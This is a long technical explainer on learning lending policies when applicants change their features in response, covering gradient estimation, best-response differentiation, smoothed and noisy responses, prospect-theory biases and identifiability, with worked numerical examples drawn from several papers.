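The warm-up lasts 30 of 100 rounds in the simulated test and 100 of 300 in a test based on loan records. At least in the loan test, a random 20% of the records is held back from fitting, and training stops when the loss on those records stops improving.

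Chen and Li begin with the plain gradient, even though it can point the wrong way, because retraining performs steadily while the data accumulate. It also produces the variation that the response model needs. If the bank starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the plain gradient raises both, because both groups are profitable. Applicants therefore face a range of gaps, starting at 0.7 and eventually shrinking as a catches up with b. When the bank switches to the full gradient, it widens the gap again, at first through values already in its data. But the best policy has a gap of 1, so the later steps rely on the classifier's predictions beyond its data. The listed algorithm never refits the classifier, although every later round supplies new labelled records that the bank could use.

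A long warm-up can also make the policy slow to correct. A neural network policy usually ends in a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability and is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1. At an approval probability of 0.99, its slope is about 25 times smaller than at 0.5. If the warm-up brings the bank close to approving everyone, the full gradient will be small even when it clearly favours approving fewer people.

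The treatment-effect estimate τ̂ comes from a *meta-learner*, a method for estimating treatment effects using ordinary regression. The simplest meta-learner fits one regression to treated people and another to untreated people, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. For loans, one regression is enough because refused applicants bring in nothing. Chen and colleagues use linear regression in the simulated test and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, in the loan test. Trees are acceptable here because the score-function form uses only the value of τ̂, not its slope.

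Errors in τ̂ affect both terms of the gradient. When the bank approves everyone, the derivative with respect to a is τ(0) − τ(1)/2 = −0.3. If the bank overestimated τ(0) as 0.6, it would calculate +0.1 instead and keep approving everyone, even with a perfect response model.

The data for the two estimates also arrive at different speeds. The bank sees what applicants report on the day they apply, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the default rate may take several years to observe. In the listed algorithm, the bank updates τ̂ only during the warm-up, so the later steps don't have to wait for outcomes. Even so, 30 rounds of mortgages would take decades if the bank had to wait for each round to succeed or fail before starting the next. The method suits coupons much better, because their results arrive within days.

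### One update with ten applicants

Suppose the two-value bank has a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, and lending is worth 0.2 at u = 0 and 1 at u = 1. After its warm-up, the bank fits a simple response model, q(1 given ζ) = 1/(1 + e^(−2.2(b − a))). At the current gap, b − a = 0.3, the model predicts that 66% of applicants report 1, and its slope with respect to the gap is 0.49. The true values are 65% and 0.5.

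Four of the ten applicants report 0 and six report 1. The table gives each applicant's contribution to the gradient, with the a component before the b component.

| Reported u | Applicants | Direct term | π · τ | Slope of log q | Response term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (0.2, 0) | 0.1 | (1.45, −1.45) | (0.145, −0.145) |
| 1 | 6 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.75, 0.75) | (−0.60, 0.60) |

For this model, the slope of log q with respect to the gap is 2.2 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.75 for a report of 1 and −2.2 × 0.66 = −1.45 for a report of 0. Raising b widens the gap and raising a narrows it, which gives the signs in the fifth column.

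Adding the two terms and averaging over the ten applicants gives −0.22 for a and 0.90 for b. The true derivatives are −0.28 and 1.00, so the estimate is reasonable for such a small batch. The plain gradient would be 0.08 and 0.60, which has the wrong sign for a. The exact sum, using the same classifier and batch, gives −0.27 and 0.95. It is closer because it doesn't use the batch to weight the two values of u in the response term, and this batch contained more people at 0 than expected.

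The last step converts these derivatives into derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose a and b are each the sigmoid of one parameter, so that their slopes are a(1 − a) = 0.25 and b(1 − b) = 0.16. The gradient for the two parameters is then −0.056 and 0.144. A step with a learning rate of 1 lowers a to 0.486 and raises b to 0.822, and the policy value rises from 0.555 to 0.581. The same step with the plain gradient raises a to 0.505 and b to 0.815, for a value of 0.569. The plain gradient still improves the policy here because raising b helps in both terms. Moving a in the wrong direction will matter more once b is close to 1.

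### Why Adagrad replaces momentum

During the warm-up, Chen and colleagues use Adam, a common optimiser that updates the parameters using a running average of past gradients. This average, called *momentum*, normally steadies training. But here the past gradients were computed from reports that people made under earlier policies, so they may point the wrong way.

The problem is clearest at the switch to the full gradient. Near a = b = 1, the plain derivative for a is +0.1 and the full one is −0.3. With the usual setting, the optimiser's new average gradient is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the latest gradient. If the average starts at 0.1, it becomes 0.06, then 0.024, then −0.008. The bank would therefore raise a for two more rounds after learning that it should lower a, and each round affects a real batch of applicants. Chen and colleagues avoid this by resetting the optimiser at the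 switch. A milder version of the problem remains, because every later step also changes the reports.

They therefore recommend Adagrad after the warm-up. It divides each parameter's current gradient by the square root of the sum of that parameter's squared gradients so far, including the current one. Past gradients affect the size of a step but not its direction. On the first step after a reset, the ratio is 1 or −1, so with a learning rate of 0.05 every parameter moves by 0.05, however small its gradient. This helps a policy that the warm-up has left on the flat part of the sigmoid.

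Adagrad's steps also shrink over time, because the sum of squared gradients only grows. With a constant gradient, the seventieth step is about an eighth the size of the first. Some of the method's stability late in training may come from this shrinkage rather than from the quality of the gradient.

### Turning a continuous feature into levels

The classifier needs u to take finitely many values. If u were continuous, the input would be a curve of approval probabilities and the output a probability density, both much harder to handle. Chen and colleagues also argue that a finite list is realistic, since most applicants could pick the best of several options but few could find the best point on a complicated curve.

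The best number of levels within the recommended 5 to 20 depends on how many applicants there are per round and how often the bank can deploy a new policy. With more levels, there are fewer reports at each one. A batch of 3,000 spread over 20 levels averages 150 per level, and the rarest levels will have far fewer. When Chen and colleagues recorded a feature at ten levels instead of five, they lengthened the warm-up to 90 rounds. With fewer levels, the bank has to treat different people as if they were the same, though this did little harm in their tests when agents really had 15 or 50 options.

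A deployer can also encourage people to behave as if there were only a few options. Suppose the bank approves applicants with probability 0.2 if they hold less than 30% of their savings in cash, 0.5 if they hold from 30% up to 60%, and 0.9 if they hold 60% or more. This is a *piecewise-constant* policy. Suppose too that moving all of one's savings would cost 2 in units of approval probability, so that moving 10% costs 0.2. Four applicants then choose as follows:

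| Starting share in cash | Best option | Gain in approval chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay | none | none |
| 20% | Move to 30% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 35% | Stay | none | none |
| 50% | Move to 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Nobody moves to 45%, because it gives the same approval chance as 30% and takes more effort to reach. Chen and colleagues prove this in general for one continuous feature. They assume that people choose the option they value most and strictly prefer the nearer of two options with the same approval chance. Everyone who moves then ends up at the edge of a step or as close to it as possible.

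The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone moves to a point strictly inside a step. They can't have started on that step, because they would have had the same chance of approval without moving. If they started below it, the step's lower edge offers the same chance and is nearer. If they started above it, any point slightly closer to the upper edge is better. The upper edge belongs to the next step, so people moving down stop just short of it. When the chance of approval rises with u, nobody gains by moving down, so everyone who moves lands exactly on a lower edge.

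Chen and Li therefore advise deployers, "Do not Fully Personalize". If the bank makes its policy less detailed, applicants' behaviour becomes simpler and easier to learn. But the result depends on people knowing where the edges are and being able to land on them. An applicant can move exactly 10% of their savings, but a student retaking an English test can't choose their exact score, and may aim well above the threshold to be safe.

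The result also doesn't cover people who stay where they are, and they remain spread across each step. This creates a problem for τ̂. Suppose lending to someone is worth exactly their share of cash, and the people already on the middle step average 45%. If an equal number of movers then arrives at 30%, the average value of that step falls from 0.45 to 0.375. The bank sees only the level, so the treatment effect at that level depends on the policy, but the gradient formula assumes it doesn't. Chen and colleagues say they cannot characterise how discretisation affects the accuracy of the gradient, partly because some agents don't move.

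Several continuous features are even harder to handle, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three features with ten levels each give 1,000 combinations, so the classifier would need 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. To stay within 20 combinations, the bank could use at most two features with four levels each, or four features with two. The piecewise-constant result also weakens. Suppose the bank's top step requires at least 60% in cash and a credit score of at least 700. Someone with 40% in cash and a score of 750 moves to 60% and keeps the same score, while someone else moves to 60% with a score of 810. Both are on the boundary of the step, but people who move no longer gather at a few points.

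Chen and colleagues suggest grouping people into clusters and treating each cluster as a level, but leave this to future work. The policy would have to give everyone in a cluster the same approval chance, and applicants would need to know which cluster they belong to and how to join another. That is much harder to explain than a threshold on one feature.

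## Deriving the response from an assumed utility

A learned classifier needs thousands of records of people facing different approval chances. An older method replaces most of those records with an assumption about what people want. The bank writes down each applicant's utility, usually the approval probability minus the cost of changing the report, solves for the report that maximises it, and differentiates that solution with respect to θ. The derivative is the factor ∂φ/∂θ in the pathwise form of the gradient, so the bank can compute the response term before anyone has responded to the policy.

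### Differentiating the best response

Suppose an applicant who starts at u₀ reports the value u* that maximises π_θ(u, v) − c(u, u₀), where u is now continuous and may stand for several features. At the maximum, a tiny further change in u gains nothing:

∇_u π_θ(u*, v) − ∇_u c(u*, u₀) = 0.

If the bank changes θ slightly, u* shifts so that this equation still holds. Differentiating it with respect to θ, while remembering that u* depends on θ, gives

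∇²_uu(π − c) · du*/dθ + ∇²_uθ π = 0.

The cost drops out of the second term because it doesn't depend on θ. Solving for the slope of the response gives

du*/dθ = −[∇²_uu(π − c)]⁻¹ ∇²_uθ π.

This method, called *implicit differentiation*, gives the slope of u* without a formula for u*. The matrix in brackets measures how sharply the applicant's utility curves at its peak, and the last factor measures how a change in θ alters the incentive to move a little further.

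The formula holds under four conditions. Both π and c must be twice differentiable near u*. The applicant can't be at a limit, such as already holding all their savings in cash. The matrix in brackets must be invertible. No other value of u can be equally good, because a tiny change in θ could then make the applicant switch to it.

### Two applicants facing a smooth score

Let u be the share of savings held in cash. The bank approves with probability π(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u − t)/0.2)), an S-shaped curve that reaches one half at u = t. Moving costs 2(u − u₀)², which has a second derivative of 4. The only parameter is t, and the formula reduces to du*/dt = −π″/(4 − π″), where π″ is the second derivative of π at the reported value. With t = 0.6, two applicants respond as follows:

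| Starting share | Reported share | Approval probability | π″ | du*/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 37% | 1.56 | −0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 76% | −2.37 | +0.37 |

If the bank raises t slightly, the applicant who started at 0.20 reports less cash and the one who started at 0.60 reports more. Raising t shifts the curve to the right, which puts the lower applicant on a flatter part, where reporting extra cash helps less, and the higher applicant on a steeper part, where it helps more. A single average response would hide the fact that the two applicants move in opposite directions.

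The calculation works because the curve's second derivative never exceeds 2.4, while the cost's is 4, so every applicant's utility has a single peak. If the 0.2 in the formula fell below about 0.155, some applicants' utilities would have two peaks, and those applicants' best responses could jump from one peak to the other.

*Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) gives an exact version of this condition for a college that admits everyone above a cutoff. Students can't control their exam scores exactly, so each faces a smooth probability of getting in even though the cutoff is hard. If the noise is normally distributed and the cost has a second derivative of at least α in every direction, the best response is unique and changes smoothly whenever the variance of the noise exceeds 1/(α√(2πe)), about 0.24/α, and the student isn't at a limit. With the bank's α of 4, the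 standard deviation has to be more than about 0.25, a quarter of the whole range of u. Few people are that unsure of their own bank balance, though students may well be that unsure of an exam result.

### What a hard threshold does to the derivative

Now suppose the bank approves everyone with u ≥ t and refuses everyone else. Approval adds 1 to an applicant's utility and moving from u₀ to u subtracts 2(u − u₀)², so an applicant will move at most 0.71 to reach the threshold. As the bank lowers t from 1, an applicant who starts at 0.20 stays there until t reaches 0.91, then jumps to 0.91. After that, they report exactly t until it falls to 0.20.

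The formula does not work here. π is flat on either side of the threshold, so its derivatives and the computed response are zero there. At the threshold itself, where the applicant ends up, π has no derivative.

One repair is to set the slope to 1 for people who move, since they report exactly t. This still leaves out the jump, which can matter more. Suppose applicants' starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lending to someone who reports u is worth u, and t = 0.8. The 71% of applicants who start between 0.09 and 0.8 move up to the threshold. If the bank raises t by 0.01, each of them becomes worth 0.01 more, a gain of 0.0071. But the 1% of applicants who started closest to 0.09 give up, and the bank loses the roughly 0.8 that each was worth, or 0.008 in total, so the overall effect is a small loss. A bank that differentiates each applicant's response separately counts only the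 gain and keeps raising the threshold.

### The smoothed response

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) made this approach work with ordinary machine-learning software, and later work builds on it. The paper addresses prediction when people game a classifier without changing their true class, and it aims for accuracy on the features they report. Training needs a set of original features with correct labels and a known cost function. At each step the software computes how everyone in the training set would respond to the current classifier, measures the loss on those responses, and differentiates through them.

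The classifier's decision is −1 or +1, so they replace the jump between the two with a smooth curve. For a score z and a temperature T, it is

½√((z/T + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/T − 1)² + 1).

As T falls, the curve gets closer to a hard step. They chose this curve because the first half is convex and the second, with its minus sign, is concave. Maximising a concave function is easy, so only the convex half causes trouble, and the *convex-concave procedure* deals with it in three steps:

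1. Replace the convex half with its tangent line at the person's current position.
2. Find the position that maximises the resulting concave function minus the cost.
3. Move there and repeat until the position stops changing.

For someone with a score of −1 whose utility falls by the square of the distance moved, the procedure at T = 1 goes from −1 to −0.78, −0.73 and −0.72, and soon settles. In the reported experiments, most runs needed at most five rounds. The last concave problem is then passed to a *differentiable optimisation layer*, a part of a neural network whose output is the solution to an optimisation problem. The layer finds the slope of the solution by differentiating the problem's optimality conditions, as in the formula for du*/dθ.

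The smoothing distorts the response. The person at −1 would move to 0 under the real, hard classifier, since acceptance is worth 2 and the move costs 1. The smoothed version moves them only 0.28. Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this. At T = 0.2 the highest peak is near 0.19, but the procedure starts at −1 and stops at a small local peak near −0.98, so the software predicts almost no movement. Levanon and Rosenfeld trained at T = 1 and simulated the test responses at T = 0.2. People who start closer to the boundary do move at that temperature, and in their tests enough people moved to ruin a classifier that didn't account for the movement.

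The table shows accuracy in three of the tests. The wrong assumption was a linear cost in the first test, a cost four times too high in the second, and free movement in the third, where people could actually move only along a curve.

| Test | Ignoring the response | Wrong assumption about the response | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam accounts on a social network | 54% | 69% at best | 80% |
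| Cost not known exactly | not reported | 74% | 91% |
| Movement only along a curve | 89% | 52% | 98% |

The spam classifier scored 81% when nobody moved, so the method recovered nearly all of the loss. In the second test, a classifier trained on the true cost reached 100%, while training against the worst cost in a range around the estimate gave the 91%. The third test is the most worrying for a deployer, because using the wrong response model did far worse than using none. The method reached 98% by learning the curve from the data, then allowing people to move only along it.

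All of these responses were simulated, and in the spam test the simulated people had the same cost function as the model. The results therefore show that the optimisation works when the assumed utility is right, but they can't show how often it is right. Chen and colleagues say they learn the response instead to avoid having to specify a utility.

The method also requires the score to be linear in the features people can change, although it can depend on the fixed features in any way. Levanon and Rosenfeld used this freedom to predict bankruptcy with a recurrent neural network, letting each firm alter only its latest accounts. Their network did about 15 percentage points better than one that ignored the firms' response.

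### Non-linear classifiers

When the score h is a neural network in the manipulable features too, the usual approach is to replace the yes-or-no decision with h itself and run gradient ascent on h(z) − c(x, z). *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) shows why this predicts people's responses poorly. Suppose that h(z) = z, the cost is half the squared distance, and the classifier accepts scores of 0 or more. Gradient ascent then moves everyone by exactly 1. Someone at −0.3 goes to 0.7, at about eleven times the necessary cost. Someone at −1.5 stops at −0.5 and is still rejected, although reaching 0 would have been worth the cost.

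Geary and colleagues rewrite the person's problem as finding the cheapest point that the classifier accepts, provided that it costs less than 2, the value of going from −1 to +1. To solve it, they form the *Lagrangian*, which turns each constraint into a penalty with its own adjustable price:

L = c(x, z) − λ(h(z) − ε) + μ(c(x, z) − 2), with λ, μ ≥ 0.

Here ε is a small safety margin. The algorithm adjusts z to lower L and adjusts λ and μ to raise it, resetting λ or μ to zero if it becomes negative. While the classifier rejects z, λ keeps rising and pulls z towards acceptance. At the end, the algorithm checks that z is accepted and affordable, and returns the person to x if it isn't.

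The paper gives convex h and c as an example of when this finds the true best response, but h should be concave. With the convex score h(z) = z² − 1, someone at 0.1 could settle at −1 even though +1 is nearer.

The first results were modest. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, a small neural network scored 73.6% on unaltered data and 50.0% once people responded in the Lagrangian way. Training on Lagrangian responses raised the score on those responses to 54.3% but lowered the score on unaltered data to 62.5%.

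That training recomputed the responses at every step but held them fixed when differentiating, so it used only the direct term. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, added the response term by applying implicit differentiation to the optimality conditions of the Lagrangian problem. The exact derivative requires inverting a large matrix, so they approximated the inverse with the first few terms of a series. The paper prints the λ term with a plus sign, which would push people towards rejection, so an implementation needs the minus sign used above.

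They compared the methods on nine datasets, setting the cost so that about half the people in each could game a simple linear classifier. The table gives accuracy on five of the nine after people respond.

| Dataset | Ignoring the response | Direct term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
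| HR analytics | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mobile | 62.2% | 86.0% | 64.5% |

The full gradient had the highest accuracy on six datasets, tied on one and lost on two, and its lead exceeded the margins of error only on the first three in the table. The paper is too generous in describing it as consistently better. On the mobile data it lost by more than 21 points. One possible reason is that the derivative accounts for people who keep moving to the boundary but not those who switch between moving and staying put. Leaving out those who switch can reverse the sign of the gradient, as in the example of the bank's threshold.

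### Noise as a cure for the jump

The jump comes from assuming that everyone knows the threshold exactly and can land on it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that real data contradict this. If everyone responded perfectly, many people would sit exactly at a cutoff and nobody just below it. In 2003 many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff, but the distribution of scores shows no spike or gap there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no jump where the site rounds up to the next half star. Marks in New York's school-leaving exams did show a jump at the pass line while teachers could raise marks over it, but the jump disappeared after a marking reform. Sharp bunching seems to require exact knowledge of the rule and exact control over one's score. This also counts against Chen and colleagues' advice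 to use stepped policies, which relies on people landing on the edges of the steps.

Letting people's costs differ doesn't solve the problem, because costs affect whether someone moves but not where they stop. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead let each person misperceive the threshold. Someone facing a threshold t sees t plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and responds optimally to the threshold they see.

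In the earlier example of the bank's hard threshold at 0.8, with σ = 0.1, an applicant who starts at 0.05 will move if the threshold they see is below 0.76, which happens 33% of the time. If the bank raises t to 0.81, the chance falls to 30%. The noise gives the bank a nonzero derivative to follow, since without it this applicant would never move. Across the population, moving the threshold by δ changes the share of people who report values in any given range by at most δ/(2σ), so more noise makes the response smoother.

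Noise also changes which threshold is best. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared many possible response models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody is worse off when the threshold falls. Among these models, under mild assumptions, the deployer's best threshold is highest when people are perfectly rational, so deserving applicants have to spend the most to reach it. A bank that wrongly assumes perfect rationality therefore burdens its good customers for no benefit.

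The deployer can estimate σ by asking people where they think the threshold is, without deploying anything. But the theorem gives only a weak guarantee when the estimate is wrong. With one feature, a true σ of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.11, the bound allows the error rate to be up to 46 percentage points above the best possible, though the real gap is probably much smaller.

### People who are not fully rational

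Random errors cancel out on average, but some human errors are systematic. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds three of these into the utility, drawing on *prospect theory*, a standard account of how people judge risky choices. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, so the utility multiplies the cost of changing by 2.25 by default. They judge outcomes against a rough idea of their current position. They also overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones.

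The last of these is enough to change a decision. A rational applicant would accept a cost of 0.3 to raise their approval probability from 0.4 to 0.8. To an applicant with the default distortion, 0.4 feels like 0.39 and 0.8 feels like 0.68. The gain feels like 0.28, which is less than the cost, so they stay at 0.4.

A classifier built for rational people can then go wrong in two ways. It may guard against moves that people never make, setting its threshold too high and rejecting good applicants. Or people may move further than it expects, and it accepts bad ones. Over six datasets, classifiers trained on rational responses were 5 to 8 points less accurate when the simulated people had these biases. Training on the biased responses instead raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points. The test was favourable because the simulated people had the kinds of bias that the model includes. To fit the biases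 to real people, Lv and colleagues need each person's features from before and after the change, and a bank rarely has those from before.

### Assumed utility or learned classifier

Assuming a utility helps because it leaves little to estimate. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) study a deployer who tries out random policies, fits a response model with a few parameters, and then deploys the policy that is best under the model. They prove that this policy's loss exceeds the best policy's by at most twice the sum of two errors. The first comes from assuming the wrong form of model, and more data does not remove it. The second comes from limited data and, for a broad class of problems, shrinks like 1/√n in the number of samples n, so four times the data halves it. For comparison, they cite a method that assumes no such form and whose error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)),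 where d is the number of policy parameters. For the 1,351-parameter policy in Chen and colleagues' test, halving that error would take 2^1352 times the data.

Using a wrong model of how people respond can still give a lower error than using no model. In one of Lin and Zrnic's examples, a forecaster's prediction θ makes a coin land heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², but the forecaster's model leaves out the squared term. With μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the lowest possible squared error is 0.200. The forecaster gets 0.205 with the wrong model and 0.216 by retraining, without a model of the response, until the forecast is stable.

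The same trade-off appears for the bank with two kinds of applicant. Suppose the bank knows that half the applicants start at 0, and assumes that their costs of moving to 1 are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. It can fit this model after one round with a gap of 0.3 between the two approval chances. If 65% report 1, then 30% of those at 0 moved, so the maximum cost is 1. The model then predicts that approving everyone at 1 and refusing everyone at 0 will move all applicants to 1 and earn 1.0, which is correct if the assumption holds. A learned classifier would need many rounds with different gaps to make this prediction, and would still have to extrapolate to a gap of 1.

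But suppose half the applicants at 0 can't move at all, and the others have costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. At a gap of 0.3, exactly 30% still move, so more rounds at that gap would only make the bank more confident in the wrong model. When it refuses everyone at 0, it earns 0.75 instead of the 1.0 it predicted. The best policy approves half of those at 0 and earns 0.775, so the bank loses only 0.025 by its mistake, and it still earns more than the 0.6 it would get by approving everyone. A classifier trained on gaps up to 0.7 would have learned that the response stops growing at 0.5. The bank finds this out only after deploying the new policy, when 75% of applicants report 1 instead of the predicted 100%.

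## What the data can reveal about the response

A learned classifier needs no assumption about applicants' costs, but its slope can still be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. The classifier estimates how reports differ between applicants who faced different approval chances, while the gradient depends on how the same applicants' reports would change if the bank changed their chances. These agree only if the applicants who face different chances are otherwise alike, and a policy that uses people's features usually gives different chances to different kinds of people.

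### Two groups with different starting points

Suppose half the applicants are young and half are old. Twenty percent of the young and 80% of the old start at u = 1, but the bank sees only what they report. As before, an applicant who starts at 0 moves to 1 with probability equal to the gap between the two approval chances. If a fraction s of a group starts at 1 and the group faces a gap g, a share s + (1 − s)g reports 1. This share therefore rises with the gap at a slope of 0.8 among the young and 0.2 among the old.

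The bank's policy depends on age, so the two groups can face different gaps. The last column shows the slope a classifier would have if the gap were its only input.

| Gap for the young | Gap for the old | Young reporting 1 | Old reporting 1 | Slope without age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 36% | 88% | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 36% | 80% | −2.2 |

In the first row, the shares differ by 52 percentage points. If the young had faced a gap of 0.4, 52% of them would have reported 1 instead of 36%. So only 16 of the 52 points are a response to the gap, and the other 36 come from differences in where people started.

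The second row is more dangerous and could easily arise. A bank that has learned that older applicants repay well will approve them at either value, which leaves them no gap. In its records, people with no gap then mostly report 1, so the classifier predicts that a wider gap would drive people away from 1. Suppose the young face approval chances of 0.7 and 0.9. The true derivative of the bank's gain per young applicant with respect to the 0.7 is −0.48, so the bank should lower that chance. With a slope of −2.2, the bank calculates +1.80. The plain gradient also has the wrong sign but is only +0.13, so using a confounded response model can be worse than using none.

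Like the error from a wrong model form in Lin and Zrnic's bound, this error stays the same however many applicants the bank adds.

### Where the assumption enters

Chen and colleagues start from the identity p(x; π) = p(u given v, ζ) · p(v), which holds for any policy. They then drop v from the first factor, a step that their proof and Chen and Li's slides label "conditional independence". Their justification is that v affects an agent's decision only through ζ. But a report also depends on where the agent started:

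p(u given v, ζ) = Σ over u₀ of p(u given u₀, ζ) · p(u₀ given v).

The justification removes v from the first factor in this sum but leaves it in the second. Dropping v altogether is valid only if u₀ is unrelated to v once ζ is known, and this must hold for every policy the bank might deploy. In the first row of the table, the gap identifies a person's age, so age adds nothing once the gap is known, yet the slope is wrong. If the bank swapped the two gaps, the share reporting 1 at a gap of 0.2 would be 84% instead of 36%, so no single function of ζ describes both policies.

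Chen and colleagues' own simulations, where u₀ depends on v, break this condition. For most agents in the simulated test, one starting level is several times as likely as any other. In the loan test, the fixed features determine u₀ exactly, because it is a credit score that a random forest computes from them.

The fitted model may have avoided the problem, because the appendix lists v among its inputs. The main text and the slides list only ζ, but the size of the network fits the appendix. Chen and colleagues gave each hidden layer twice as many units as there are fixed features and levels of u combined, which is 2 × (20 + 5) = 50 in the simulated test. That is a natural choice for a network that takes all 25 as inputs. If v was an input, their good results support a model that includes v, and are little evidence for the formula that leaves it out.

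### Why adding the fixed features may not be enough

Suppose the bank adds age to the classifier's inputs, and its data come from the policy in the first row of the table, under which each age group faced only one gap. A classifier that predicts 36% for the young and 88% for the old, whatever the gap, fits the data perfectly and has a slope of zero. A classifier that ignores age and has a slope of 2.6 fits just as well. The true response also fits perfectly, so the bank can't tell from these data which of the three is correct.

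A second policy makes it possible to estimate each group's response if it changes that group's gap. Suppose the bank now gives both groups a gap of 0.3. The share reporting 1 rises from 36% to 44% among the young and falls from 88% to 86% among the old. Dividing these changes by the changes in the gap, 0.1 and −0.1, gives the correct slopes of 0.8 and 0.2. Fitting a line to both rounds together without age as an input still gives a slope of 2.6.

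The bank could also make the gap unrelated to age. If each group faced gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 equally often, 60% of applicants would report 1 at the smaller gap and 70% at the larger, a slope of 0.5. This is the correct average slope, and the classifier can estimate it without data on age. But if the bank used this average to set separate approval chances for each group, it would underestimate the response of the young and overestimate that of the old.

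### When one policy is enough

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied the same difficulty for predictions that change outcomes. For example, a lender's prediction of default sets the interest rate, which affects whether the borrower defaults. They assume that people's features don't respond to the prediction. Their results still apply here because the bank's fixed features, v, don't respond either. Here v corresponds to their features, ζ to their prediction and the reported u to their outcome.

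An effect is *identifiable* if every function that satisfies the analyst's assumptions and agrees with the truth on the combinations of features and prediction in the data also agrees with it everywhere else. The effect of a prediction is not identifiable in general when the prediction is a deterministic function of the features, because some function of the features alone fits the data equally well.

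The bank's policy approves each applicant with some probability. This randomness helps to estimate τ, because the bank sees how similar people fare with and without a loan. It doesn't help to estimate the response, because applicants respond to the probability itself, which is a deterministic function of v under any one policy.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which one deployed model is enough:

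- **Random predictions.** The effect is identifiable for a new model if each person's new prediction is one that the old model could have given them. Noise that can take any value satisfies this for every new model, while bounded noise covers only models close to the old one.
- **A predictor more complex than the direct effect.** Suppose that the outcome is αx + β·(prediction) and that the prediction is γx² + ξx. Only the prediction contains a squared term, so any curvature in the outcomes must come from it, and this reveals β as long as γ isn't zero.
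- **Discrete predictions.** If the prediction jumps at some value of x while everything else varies smoothly, the jump in outcomes at that point is due to the prediction.

The second and third also require *separability*, meaning the effect of the prediction is the same for everyone. This fails for the two groups above, because a wider gap moves four times as many of the young as of the old. Without separability, a jump in the policy still reveals the response near the jump. If the gap widens suddenly at age 25, comparing applicants aged 24 and 25 shows how people of about that age respond.

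The second condition requires the direct effect of v to be simpler than the policy, and the response model to use that fact. This is little help to Chen and colleagues, because their response model is flexible enough to imitate anything the policy does with v. In the simulated test, it has three layers, while the policy has two of the same width.

To test the conditions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated outcomes for 200,000 training examples with features from US census data. When the old predictions came from a deterministic linear model, adding them as an input made forecasts under a new model worse. The fitted model had attributed the entire effect of the features to the prediction, which is the mistake behind the slope of 2.6. When the old predictions included random noise, came from a more complex model or were rounded, adding them made the forecasts as accurate as those of a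 model trained on data from the new policy. The simulated effects were always separable, so the tests don't show how well the second and third conditions work without separability.

### Revealing the starting point

Not seeing where applicants started also limits what the bank can learn from a single policy when there is only one group. Suppose 65% of applicants report 1 at a gap of 0.3. Half may have started at 1 and 30% of the others moved there, or 65% may have started at 1 and nobody moved. If the bank closed the gap, 50% would report 1 in the first case and 65% in the second.

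Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, propose that the bank keep its policy private until people have applied, and record each applicant's original features. A refused applicant then receives several recommended changes, with the approval probability for each, and may reapply. This lets the bank observe people's features both before and after they respond.

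Each choice also narrows down the applicant's cost. Suppose an applicant has a 0.3 chance of approval, and the bank recommends either one step that raises it to 0.7 or two steps that raise it to 0.9. With a cost of α per step, they choose one step only if α is between 0.2 and 0.4. At a lower cost they would take two steps, and at a higher one they would stay where they are. Vo and colleagues assume that α follows a log-normal distribution whose centre depends on the original features. They prove that their estimates of this distribution converge to the truth, and use them to predict responses to policies the bank has never deployed.

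This approach relies on assumptions about behaviour instead of variation in the policy. The bank must know how difficult each change is relative to the others, and applicants must consider only the recommended changes. Applicants must also not have adjusted to the rule before they first apply. If websites reverse-engineer the policy, as Chen and colleagues expect, the features in the first application are already a response to it.

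### Where variation can come from

Chen and colleagues recognise that the response cannot be identified if v directly affects reports. To address this, they use variation that training already produces. The policy in each round depends on its random starting parameters and on earlier batches of applicants, both of which are unrelated to the people who arrive next. Applicants with the same v therefore face different approval chances only because they applied in different rounds. But the chances still depend on v within each round, so the classifier needs v as an input to compare applicants with the same v.

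Successive policies also have weaknesses as an experiment. If a recession led people to hold more cash while the warm-up was narrowing the gaps, the classifier would learn to predict that narrower gaps make people hold cash. The policies also follow a single path. If the two-value bank starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 and takes thirty Adam steps of about 0.05 in each parameter, a rises to 0.53 but b only to 0.98. The records then contain much information about the effect of a but little about the effect of b, unless the bank builds into the classifier the assumption that only the difference between a and b matters.

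Starting several policies from different random parameters widens the range of policies in the data. This is easy in a simulation, but a real bank would have to assign its applicants to groups at random and run a separate policy for each. The groups would then face the same recession at the same time, which removes the problem of timing. Chen and colleagues' convergence proof assumes something similar, that the warm-up policies are drawn independently instead of following one another.

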